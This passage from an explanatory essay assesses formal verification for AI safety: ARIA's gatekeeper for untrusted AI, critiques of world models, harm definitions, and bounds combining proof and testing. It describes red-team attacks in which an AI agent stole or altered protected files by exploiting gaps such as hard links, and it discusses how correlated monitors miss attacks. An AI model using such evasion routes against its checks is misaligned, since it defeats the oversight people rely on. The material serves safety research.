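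Under the proposal, a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The levels of the other parts matter just as much, because a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI is safe in the simulator. Few useful properties can be proved with a level 5 world model, because they would have to hold in every possible world. For example, a car can't always avoid collisions in a world where brakes don't work.

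Designers can mix levels of rigor within one system. They might use a rigorous model for a car's sensors and a looser one for the people around it.

### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple also designed a research programme around this idea for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a *gatekeeper*, which lets an untrusted AI act only if it can show that its actions are safe. The process has these steps:

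1. AI models help experts write a world model of the task, and the experts audit it.
2. The people affected agree on a specification, including how much risk they will accept.
3. An AI trains a controller for the task and searches for a proof that it meets the specification. The result is a *certificate*, a record that makes the proof easy to check.
4. A small, formally verified program checks the certificate.
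5. If the certificate is valid, the controller may run for a limited time. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, which does the job less well but has stronger guarantees.
6. A monitor compares incoming data with the world model and looks for signs that the model is wrong.

As with AI-written mathematical proofs, nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. The backup plays the same role as the one in the F-16's safety filter. But the gatekeeper is meant to work for many tasks, and AI would do much of the modelling that engineers did by hand for the F-16.

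### A car and a pedestrian

Self-driving is the most detailed of the eight examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give. The specification is a rulebook that ranks its rules by priority, so avoiding a collision might outrank staying in lane. The world model has to describe the rest of the car, other road users and their behaviour, the road, the weather, the time of day, and what the people involved want. The proof would show that the car obeys the rulebook in a stated set of scenarios. Outside those scenarios, a backup system must follow a shorter list of core rules.

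The example contains no numbers, but an invented scene shows what the proof might look like. A car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) past a pedestrian, and the rule is that it must never hit anyone. Because nobody can predict what the pedestrian will do, the model allows them to walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. Dalrymple and colleagues call this *nondeterminism*. The model gives a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the verifier has to prove that the car follows the rule for all of them.

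If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in

$$0.5 + \frac{10}{5} = 2.5 \text{ seconds}$$

In that time the pedestrian can walk 5 metres. So if they are at least 5 metres from the car's path when they start towards it, the car can always stop first. The plan then gets its certificate, and the proof doesn't rely on any assumptions about the pedestrian's psychology.

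But many pedestrians are closer than that. A pedestrian standing 2 metres from the car's path can reach it in a second, so the car would have to slow to 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h, to pass. A car that did this for everyone on the pavement would be too slow to be useful in a city.

To drive normally, the car needs a model that includes probabilities. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out without warning at most once in 100 million passes, and the car passes 1,000 pedestrians a day. The chance of this happening in a year is then at most about 0.4%. But the figure of one in 100 million has to come from watching pedestrians, and by the 3/*n* rule, establishing it would take 300 million passes without a single case. A large fleet could collect that much data, but the figure might change once the cars are common, if people learn that the cars always brake and start walking out in front of them.

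### ARIA's programme

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to show that a safeguarded AI could outperform existing methods in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains, running clinical trials or operating a mobile network. Dalrymple hoped this would help persuade companies and governments to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. According to the plan's estimate, such an agreement would be attractive only if gatekeepers could deliver over 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI and make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years.

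ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, 15 of them still active in August 2026. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who worked on the Vehicle language for verified controllers, co-leads one. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a planned £14.2 million for the software platform and the tools for using it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on applications.

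In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI models for the gatekeeper and moved the money to the software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary models would probably soon have most of the abilities needed.

ARIA later cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications such as electricity grids, although the teams already at work could finish. It explained that the programme had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved wrong. People can use openly available AI without a gatekeeper, so a gatekeeper cannot prevent the harm that such use might cause.

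Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Her new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce verified software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals, describes a cycle in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team spends a week attacking it, and the builders then have a week to review the results and choose the next target. The red team is included because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may miss real attacks, and the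 trusted base may contain false assumptions.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not reported a working gatekeeper on its programme page. The application featured there is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't test whether anyone can certify an AI controller for a real supply chain. The cybersecurity projects may well produce valuable software, but they won't test this either, because the safety of that software will depend much less on models of people or nature.

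### Biology and human behaviour

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so a prover lacks the premises it needs. Dickson adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades and is puzzled that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Nobody knows what much of human RNA does, for example.

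How much this matters depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention two for machines that make DNA. The first requires a machine to provably refuse to make certain known pathogens. If "known" means a fixed list of sequences, the proof is about comparing text and involves no biology, though people still have to decide what goes on the list. The second requires an AI to show, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some bound. That would take a model of how molecular structure leads to disease, and the critics are clearly right that no adequate model exists.

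One reply from proponents is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when knowledge is poor. This is correct, but for a new DNA sequence, a bound on the risk that accounts for this uncertainty might be so weak that the gatekeeper would have to refuse nearly everything.

Another reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. I think this reply is the weakest, since an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model good enough to rule out harm from every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge might also be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable.

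They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model just makes those beliefs explicit. That is an advantage because outsiders can challenge them. But some approaches need much less detailed beliefs. A clinical trial can show that a drug is reasonably safe without a model of the human body, as long as future patients resemble the ones in the trial.

The proposal models human behaviour mainly through nondeterminism, as in the pedestrian example. This works well when physics limits what people can do, since nobody can walk at 20 m/s. It works badly for a chatbot because a reader can do almost anything with an answer, and a verifier that had to account for every possible reader could approve hardly any answers.

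### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept with disputed borderline cases. Replacing it with something easier to measure is risky, because a capable AI may find ways to score well on the measure while doing damage. As a starting point, they suggest a formal definition in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

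Suppose an AI picks a treatment that gives a patient an outcome of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another treatment would have given 0.9. If harm is measured against a default outcome of 0.7, the AI has harmed the patient. If the default is 0.5, it hasn't, even though the outcome is still 0.3 lower than under the other treatment. Somebody has to choose the default, and no proof can show which choice is right.

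The sample specification in ARIA's original plan instead limits the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If a power station fails and the AI running the grid doesn't start the reserve, the AI has harmed nobody by this test, because the blackout would also have happened if the AI had done nothing. By the definition with a default, the AI did cause harm if the default is that the power stays on. AWS's example of a stranded passenger raised the same problem with failures to act.

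The proponents reply that most approaches to AI safety have to state what the AI should aim for, so this difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also point out that a requirement on a whole system can be easier to write than one on its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is fairly simple. This is a good answer for physical injuries, but it doesn't help much with harmful advice, whose effects depend on who follows it and how.

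They also want affected people to decide together how much risk is acceptable, and think written specifications would make this easier. That seems right to me, because the public can argue about a stated limit more easily than about a company's private tests.

### Checking the model against the world

Dickson argues that even with perfect scientific laws, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In some systems, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, it is 1,024 times as large after ten days, so a measurement accurate to 0.1% is by then useless for prediction. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only about ten days.

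Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone isn't enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that must come from observation. They propose estimating those facts from data and allowing generously for error. ARIA's original criteria favoured fields that scientists already understand in principle and in which small differences in starting conditions don't lead to large differences in outcome. These were sensible criteria for a first demonstration, but a success with electricity grids wouldn't have answered the objection about biology.

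The guarantee also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and ε is one in a million, the formula gives about 96.5%, so the chance of a violation could be as high as 3.5% per hour. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require an ε of about 3 in 100 billion. The formula is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a violation, when most would be harmless. But without evidence about which errors matter, nobody can justify a less pessimistic figure.

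The proponents would therefore monitor the system as it runs and switch to a backup when the data stop matching the model. They would also approve plans only for short periods. These measures are a strong reply for a car that can pull over, provided the monitor detects the error in time. They are a much weaker reply for an action that can't be undone, such as posting a vial of DNA to a customer.

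### What cheaper proofs change

AI has greatly weakened the old objection that proofs take too much work. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's call for proposals. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary language models had to write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Since then, Claude has proved that 123 libraries don't crash.

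Easier proofs also help answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection that replacing generally capable AI with verified tools would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the work to be done only once, in developing specifications and methods that later systems can reuse, and for software this now looks plausible. Tegmark describes another route in *Provably Safe AI*. Researchers used an automated tool to turn a small neural network that had learned to add into a Python program, then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but if the method scales, developers could replace some networks with verified code.

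Writing models and specifications may also get easier, because an AI can draft them or search for cases where two proposed definitions of harm give different answers. Somebody still has to decide which definition is better. Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need better tools for auditing them.

However, making proofs easier to produce does not fill gaps in knowledge of biology, improve poor measurements or correct a badly chosen default. More capable AI might eventually help by doing better science, but that would take experiments as well as proofs.

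A proof also cannot make anyone use a gatekeeper. Tegmark proposes a law banning any artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. The law could force developers to produce the bounds, but regulators would still have to judge the world models the bounds rely on.

These limits help explain why cybersecurity suits ARIA's new plan. The world model for a program is largely a description of a processor, which engineers can write down because they designed the processor. Even so, ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that work purely through code. The rest involves methods such as phishing and compromised suppliers, which proofs about the code don't cover.

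## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases depend on very different assumptions, and the evidence for those assumptions ranges from flight tests to nothing at all.

| Case | Verified part | Property | Inputs covered | Main assumption | Evidence for it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 filter | Rule that blends the pilot's command with a backup turn | The jet stays within altitude, boundary and load limits | Any smoothly varying command, from any recoverable state | A simple flight model matches the jet | Fourteen scenarios in five flights | Early interventions, bobbing, lost speed |
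| Car with a neural controller | The whole network, plus a proof about the car | The car stays within 3 units of the road's centre | Sensor readings up to 3.25 units either side | Limits on wind and sensor error; exact arithmetic | None; the car is a mathematical example | Works only for small networks |
| Robot safety module (FEARL) | A 64-neuron network that picks the action | No moving into obstacles within 20 cm | 77–91% of the indoor input space, with a small error allowance; a shield handles the rest | The laser rangefinder detects every obstacle | 18 shielded runs on a real robot | 2–12 points of success in indoor simulations |
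| Guardrail classifier | The last step, which computes the score | The classifier flags every point in a box around harmful examples | None, as every box failed | New harmful texts land in a box | 100 new examples; at most 28% landed inside for the largest model | 3–83% of harmless examples blocked |
| Bounds on answers (BEAVER) | The probabilities of answers to a prompt | The chance of breaking a rule lies between two bounds | One prompt, up to 32 tokens of answer | The judge recognises violations | Needs separate tests of the judge | None for users; 19 to 1,139 model runs per prompt |
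| Agent programs (SEVerA) | The program around each model call | The output meets the user's specification | Every permitted input, whatever the model's parameters | Library functions and axioms are correct | Left to others | A plain fallback answer when the model fails |
| Command checker (Tether) | 24 rules | Seven invariants about data, privileges and network use | Every sequence of abstract actions | The translation from system calls is correct | Fuzzing and red-teaming | 4.7% of harmless runs blocked |
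| Company rules (Greenlight) | The rule set | No conflicts or forbidden access; an engine blocks calls that break a rule | Every tool call that reaches the engine | The rules match what the company meant | Human review and replay of recorded calls | No published figures |
| Gatekeeper for general AI | A controller, through its certificate | The chance of harm stays below an agreed limit | Every situation in a world model | The world model is right | A planned runtime monitor | Unknown |

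### Where the proof meets the learned part

With the F-16 filter, FEARL, SEVerA, Tether and Greenlight, the guarantee covers almost anything the learned part might do. For the guarantee to hold this broadly, the safety condition can use only information from outside the model. AWS's sample refund rule doesn't fully meet this requirement, because it takes the order date from the agent's own call.

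Engineers also need a way to check this outside information. They can check a distance reading with a tape measure. System calls have documented meanings, so Tether's developers could generate scripts whose correct translation they already knew. FEARL's context vector hardly needs checking, because the rules apply to every value it can take. Written rules are harder to check, because only the company can say whether a rule matches what it meant. The representation space of a guardrail classifier is the hardest to check. Nobody knows which 4,096 numbers a hateful sentence should produce, so the only available test is to run the whole classifier on real text.

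Marra and colleagues describe a network that can obey its rule while misclassifying its inputs. The network takes three images of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. A proof that the network always obeys the addition rule would therefore not show that it classifies the digits correctly.

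Designers also have some choice about whether errors at the interface fall on the safe side or the dangerous side. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if the two are unrelated. This causes some needless blocks but avoids missing a real leak. FEARL's robot errs on the dangerous side when it treats a missing laser reading as open space. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a component report "unknown" when it has no valid observation.

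### Measurable hazards and hazards of meaning

Guarantees seem to be strongest when a few measurable quantities describe the hazard, and weakest when the hazard depends on meaning. An altitude floor is a single number, and the F-16 filter has a theorem about it. Hate speech has no known formula, and every box around hateful text failed. The same split appears within Tether, whose rules can stop an agent from uploading a secret file but not from adding a harmful line to a program it is allowed to edit.

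The number of quantities matters less than this suggests. Claude's no-crash proofs for 123 libraries cover inputs of up to 64 MB, and Tether's invariants cover action sequences of any length. In both cases, as with the altitude floor, a program can decide whether something has broken the requirement. BEAVER's judge can decide this for email addresses but not for toxicity.

A proof can fail in practice even when the hazard is measurable. The F-16's load limit is a single number with a one-line proof, yet that was the limit the jet exceeded in flight.

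The guardrail result is also weaker evidence for the pattern than it looks, because almost any classifier would fail on boxes with thousands of dimensions, whatever it was classifying. Kezins and colleagues do describe one limit that comes from meaning. They define harm by examples, so a kind of harm with no examples, such as encouraging self-harm, gets no certificate.

A blunt rule can still give a strong guarantee against a hazard that depends on meaning. A checker that forbids all edits to source code will stop every malicious edit, and a robot that may not carry glass will never leave a glass too near the edge of a table. Sistla and colleagues make a similar qualification when they say that no formal monitor can prevent attacks of this kind *without sacrificing usefulness*. The pattern is therefore partly about usefulness, because a program that can't decide exactly what is harmful has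 to block much more harmless behaviour than one that can.

### Measured and assumed terms in two cases

Tether and FEARL have their evidence for opposite terms of the inequality that combines proof and testing:

| Case | Assumption fails | Violation while the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | Tested: no successful attack in the last round of red-teaming | Proved to be zero |
| FEARL on the real robot | Assumed not to happen | Estimated by sampling |

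For Tether, Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent attack the system in ten tasks, five where it tried to steal a sensitive or secret file and five where it tried to change a protected one. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version. They exposed gaps such as hard links, which give one file several names, and after two sets of fixes no attack succeeded. Each task had up to 15 rounds, so there were at most 150 rounds in total. If those were independent tests, the failure rate would be below about 2% by the 3/*n* rule. If the rounds within a task were so similar that only the ten tasks count, the upper bound is about 26%. Both figures describe one attacker in a small made-up environment, and a cleverer attacker could do better. The experiment also discarded any action that a second model judged to be out of scope.

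For FEARL, the second term comes from sampling the safety module. With 100 points per box, the evidence supports a false-positive rate of about 3.7%, and the search certified 77.1% of the input space. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, it would break a rule on at most

$$0.037 \times 0.771 \approx 2.9\%$$

of its steps. Real visits are uneven, so the true bound is higher and nobody has calculated it. Keeping the shield on all the time would reduce this term to zero, as long as the robot always had a permitted action.

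That would leave the sensor term, which Corsi and colleagues exclude by requiring properly calibrated sensors. Their 18 runs without a collision measure the collision rate instead, and would give the same upper bound without any proof. A better test would be to put the rangefinder in front of a few thousand chair legs, table tops and mirrors and count how many it misses. The count might be high, but the misses would show the engineers what to fix.

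### Adding up several guarantees

Suppose a delivery robot has three verified parts, and their assumptions fail on at most 0.1%, 1% and 2% of trips. If the three guarantees together imply that the trip is safe, a trip can only be unsafe when at least one assumption fails. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the *union bound*:

$$P(\text{at least one assumption fails}) \le 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.031$$

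So at most 3.1% of trips are unsafe. This doesn't require the failures to be independent. If the rates are exact and no two failures ever happen on the same trip, the total is exactly 3.1%. If the rarer failures only happen on trips where the 2% assumption fails anyway, the total is 2%. Independence would give

$$1 - 0.999 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 3.08\%$$

which is almost the same as the union bound, so there is little reason to assume it. The sum also shows where to spend effort. Eliminating the 0.1% failure entirely only lowers the total to 3.0%, while halving the 2% failure lowers it to 2.1%.

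Independence matters far more when one part backs up another. Suppose two monitors miss 1% and 2% of attacks, and either can block an attack alone. If their misses are independent, 0.02% of attacks get past both. If independence can't be assumed, as many as 1% could get past both, because the second monitor may miss every attack that the first misses. Two monitors built on the same language model could easily come close to that 1%.

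The rates also have to use the same unit. FEARL's bound is per time step, Tether's red-team result is per attack, and BEAVER's bounds are per prompt, so they can't be added directly. Converting a rate to a larger unit can make it much higher. For example, a failure rate of 0.1% per step allows a failure in up to 50% of 500-step episodes.

Uncertainty adds up in the same way. If each of the robot's three rates is a 95% upper bound from testing, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. The testers need about 98.3% confidence in each bound to have at least 95% confidence in all three. The number of failure-free tests needed to support a rate *p* then rises from about 3/*p* to 4.1/*p*, which is about 4,100, 410 and 205 tests for the three parts.

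### A proposal for three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a standard way to divide up the safety of an AI agent. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning across three layers, with a probability attached to each layer's guarantee. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents, and bring water if needed:

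1. The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that enters rooms during rest hours or runs a camera in a bathroom.
2. The *operational layer* compares the surroundings with the conditions in which the robot may work. It cancels the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
3. The *functional layer* controls movement, partly with barrier functions like those on the F-16. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

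The functional layer also reports problems upward, so the robot can get a new plan when, for example, rearranged furniture blocks the way in Room 18.

Bensalem and colleagues give the three layers illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, so by the union bound all three layers succeed at least 77% of the time. No care home would accept a failure rate of up to 23%, and Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as targets for certification rather than usable certificates.

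The user layer's 95% is the most doubtful of the three figures. It is the highest, yet this layer has to judge intent and ethics, where guarantees are usually weakest. The figure comes from tests of other agents' safety systems, one of which correctly recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules.

Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. Bensalem and colleagues present a second lower bound of 83.0%, which adds back the cases where two layers fail together. But they calculate the exact value as 82.6%, and a lower bound can't be higher than the exact value. The formula leaves out the 0.4% of cases in which all three layers fail, so it gives an upper bound, and using it for certification would overstate the system's safety.

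They also give a second "exact" value of 85.7%, found by multiplying each layer's success rate given that the earlier layers succeeded:

$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$$

This formula is correct, but its inputs don't match the failure rates used in the other formula. With those rates, the last two factors would be about 0.92 and 0.95, and the product would again be 82.6%.

### Whether one layer can suffice

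The title's claim depends on when information becomes available. A caregiver's instructions exist before the robot looks around, the state of Room 15 becomes known when its sensors report it, and the robot's exact movements exist only once it moves. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that if a design has fewer than three separately certified stages, either something must go unchecked or the three stages must be hidden inside one component.

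A filter that only reads the plan can't detect that Room 15 is closed, however good the filter is. The paper cites a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety, and scores were much lower for behaviour (30.4%) than for content (68.4%). This fits the paper's claim that filters on text aren't enough, but it doesn't show how many layers an agent needs.

The argument for exactly three is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues say that a robot may start acting on a forbidden plan if the system waits for sensor data before checking it. But a robot can look around before it moves, so a single check could examine both the plan and the surroundings. Their best reply would be the bathroom camera, where observing is itself the harm, so a check before the sensors switch on makes sense.

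The argument is even weaker for software agents, because it relies on physical actions being hard to undo, and Tether can discard a command's effects. A checker could therefore judge both the intent and the effects of a command after it runs but before the effects become permanent.

The argument is also somewhat circular. Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that performs all the checks in order as three layers with hidden boundaries, so no design could be a counterexample. Their argument still supports a reasonable engineering recommendation to build separate parts, because they are easier to audit than one large one.

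They also claim that strengthening one layer can't make up for a weakness in another, but sometimes it can. The correct rule is that the whole system can't succeed more often than its weakest layer. In their example, the operational layer drops from 90% to 75%, and raising the other two to 99% only brings the bound to 73%, below the original 77%. If the operational layer had dropped only to 80%, the same improvements would have brought the bound to 78%.

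### From components to whole systems

Recent surveys treat extending guarantees from components to whole systems as an unsolved problem. Marra and colleagues, reporting on a 2026 workshop, call for research into when such guarantees cover the complete system, including the ordinary software around the components. Where full certification isn't feasible, they suggest probability bounds, certificates for individual components, or guarantees that apply only under stated operating conditions. All of the cases in the table use at least one of these alternatives.

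Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about machines such as cars and drones. They write that robustness tests, failure counts, proofs about simplified models and runtime monitors are all useful, but none automatically implies that the complete machine is safe. One danger they describe is a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. The planner can then reason flawlessly from an incorrect description.

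Researchers have made progress on small closed systems by verifying neural controllers, including one for emergency braking, together with a model of the machine. The ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for doing this. Zheng and colleagues say it is still a research goal to extend such competitions to contracts, translations between components and runtime interventions in systems with large AI models.

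They also warn against merging proofs, statistics, simulations and field data into a single confidence score. That warning also applies to the union bound, which produces a single number. A total of 3.1% means much less if someone measured two of the rates and guessed the third, so engineers should report the terms as well as the sum.

Another of their aims is to let engineers replace a model and redo only the affected parts of the safety argument. The nine cases differ greatly in how much has to be redone. The proofs for the F-16 filter, SEVerA and Tether still hold, but some of the test results may not, since a new coding agent might copy files in a way that Tether's fuzzer never tried. FEARL's certificate still holds after a change to the large network if nobody retrains the safety module, but the robot may then encounter different inputs, which changes the bound on violations. For the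 car, engineers have to repeat only the proof about the network, while for BEAVER and the guardrail boxes they have to start again.
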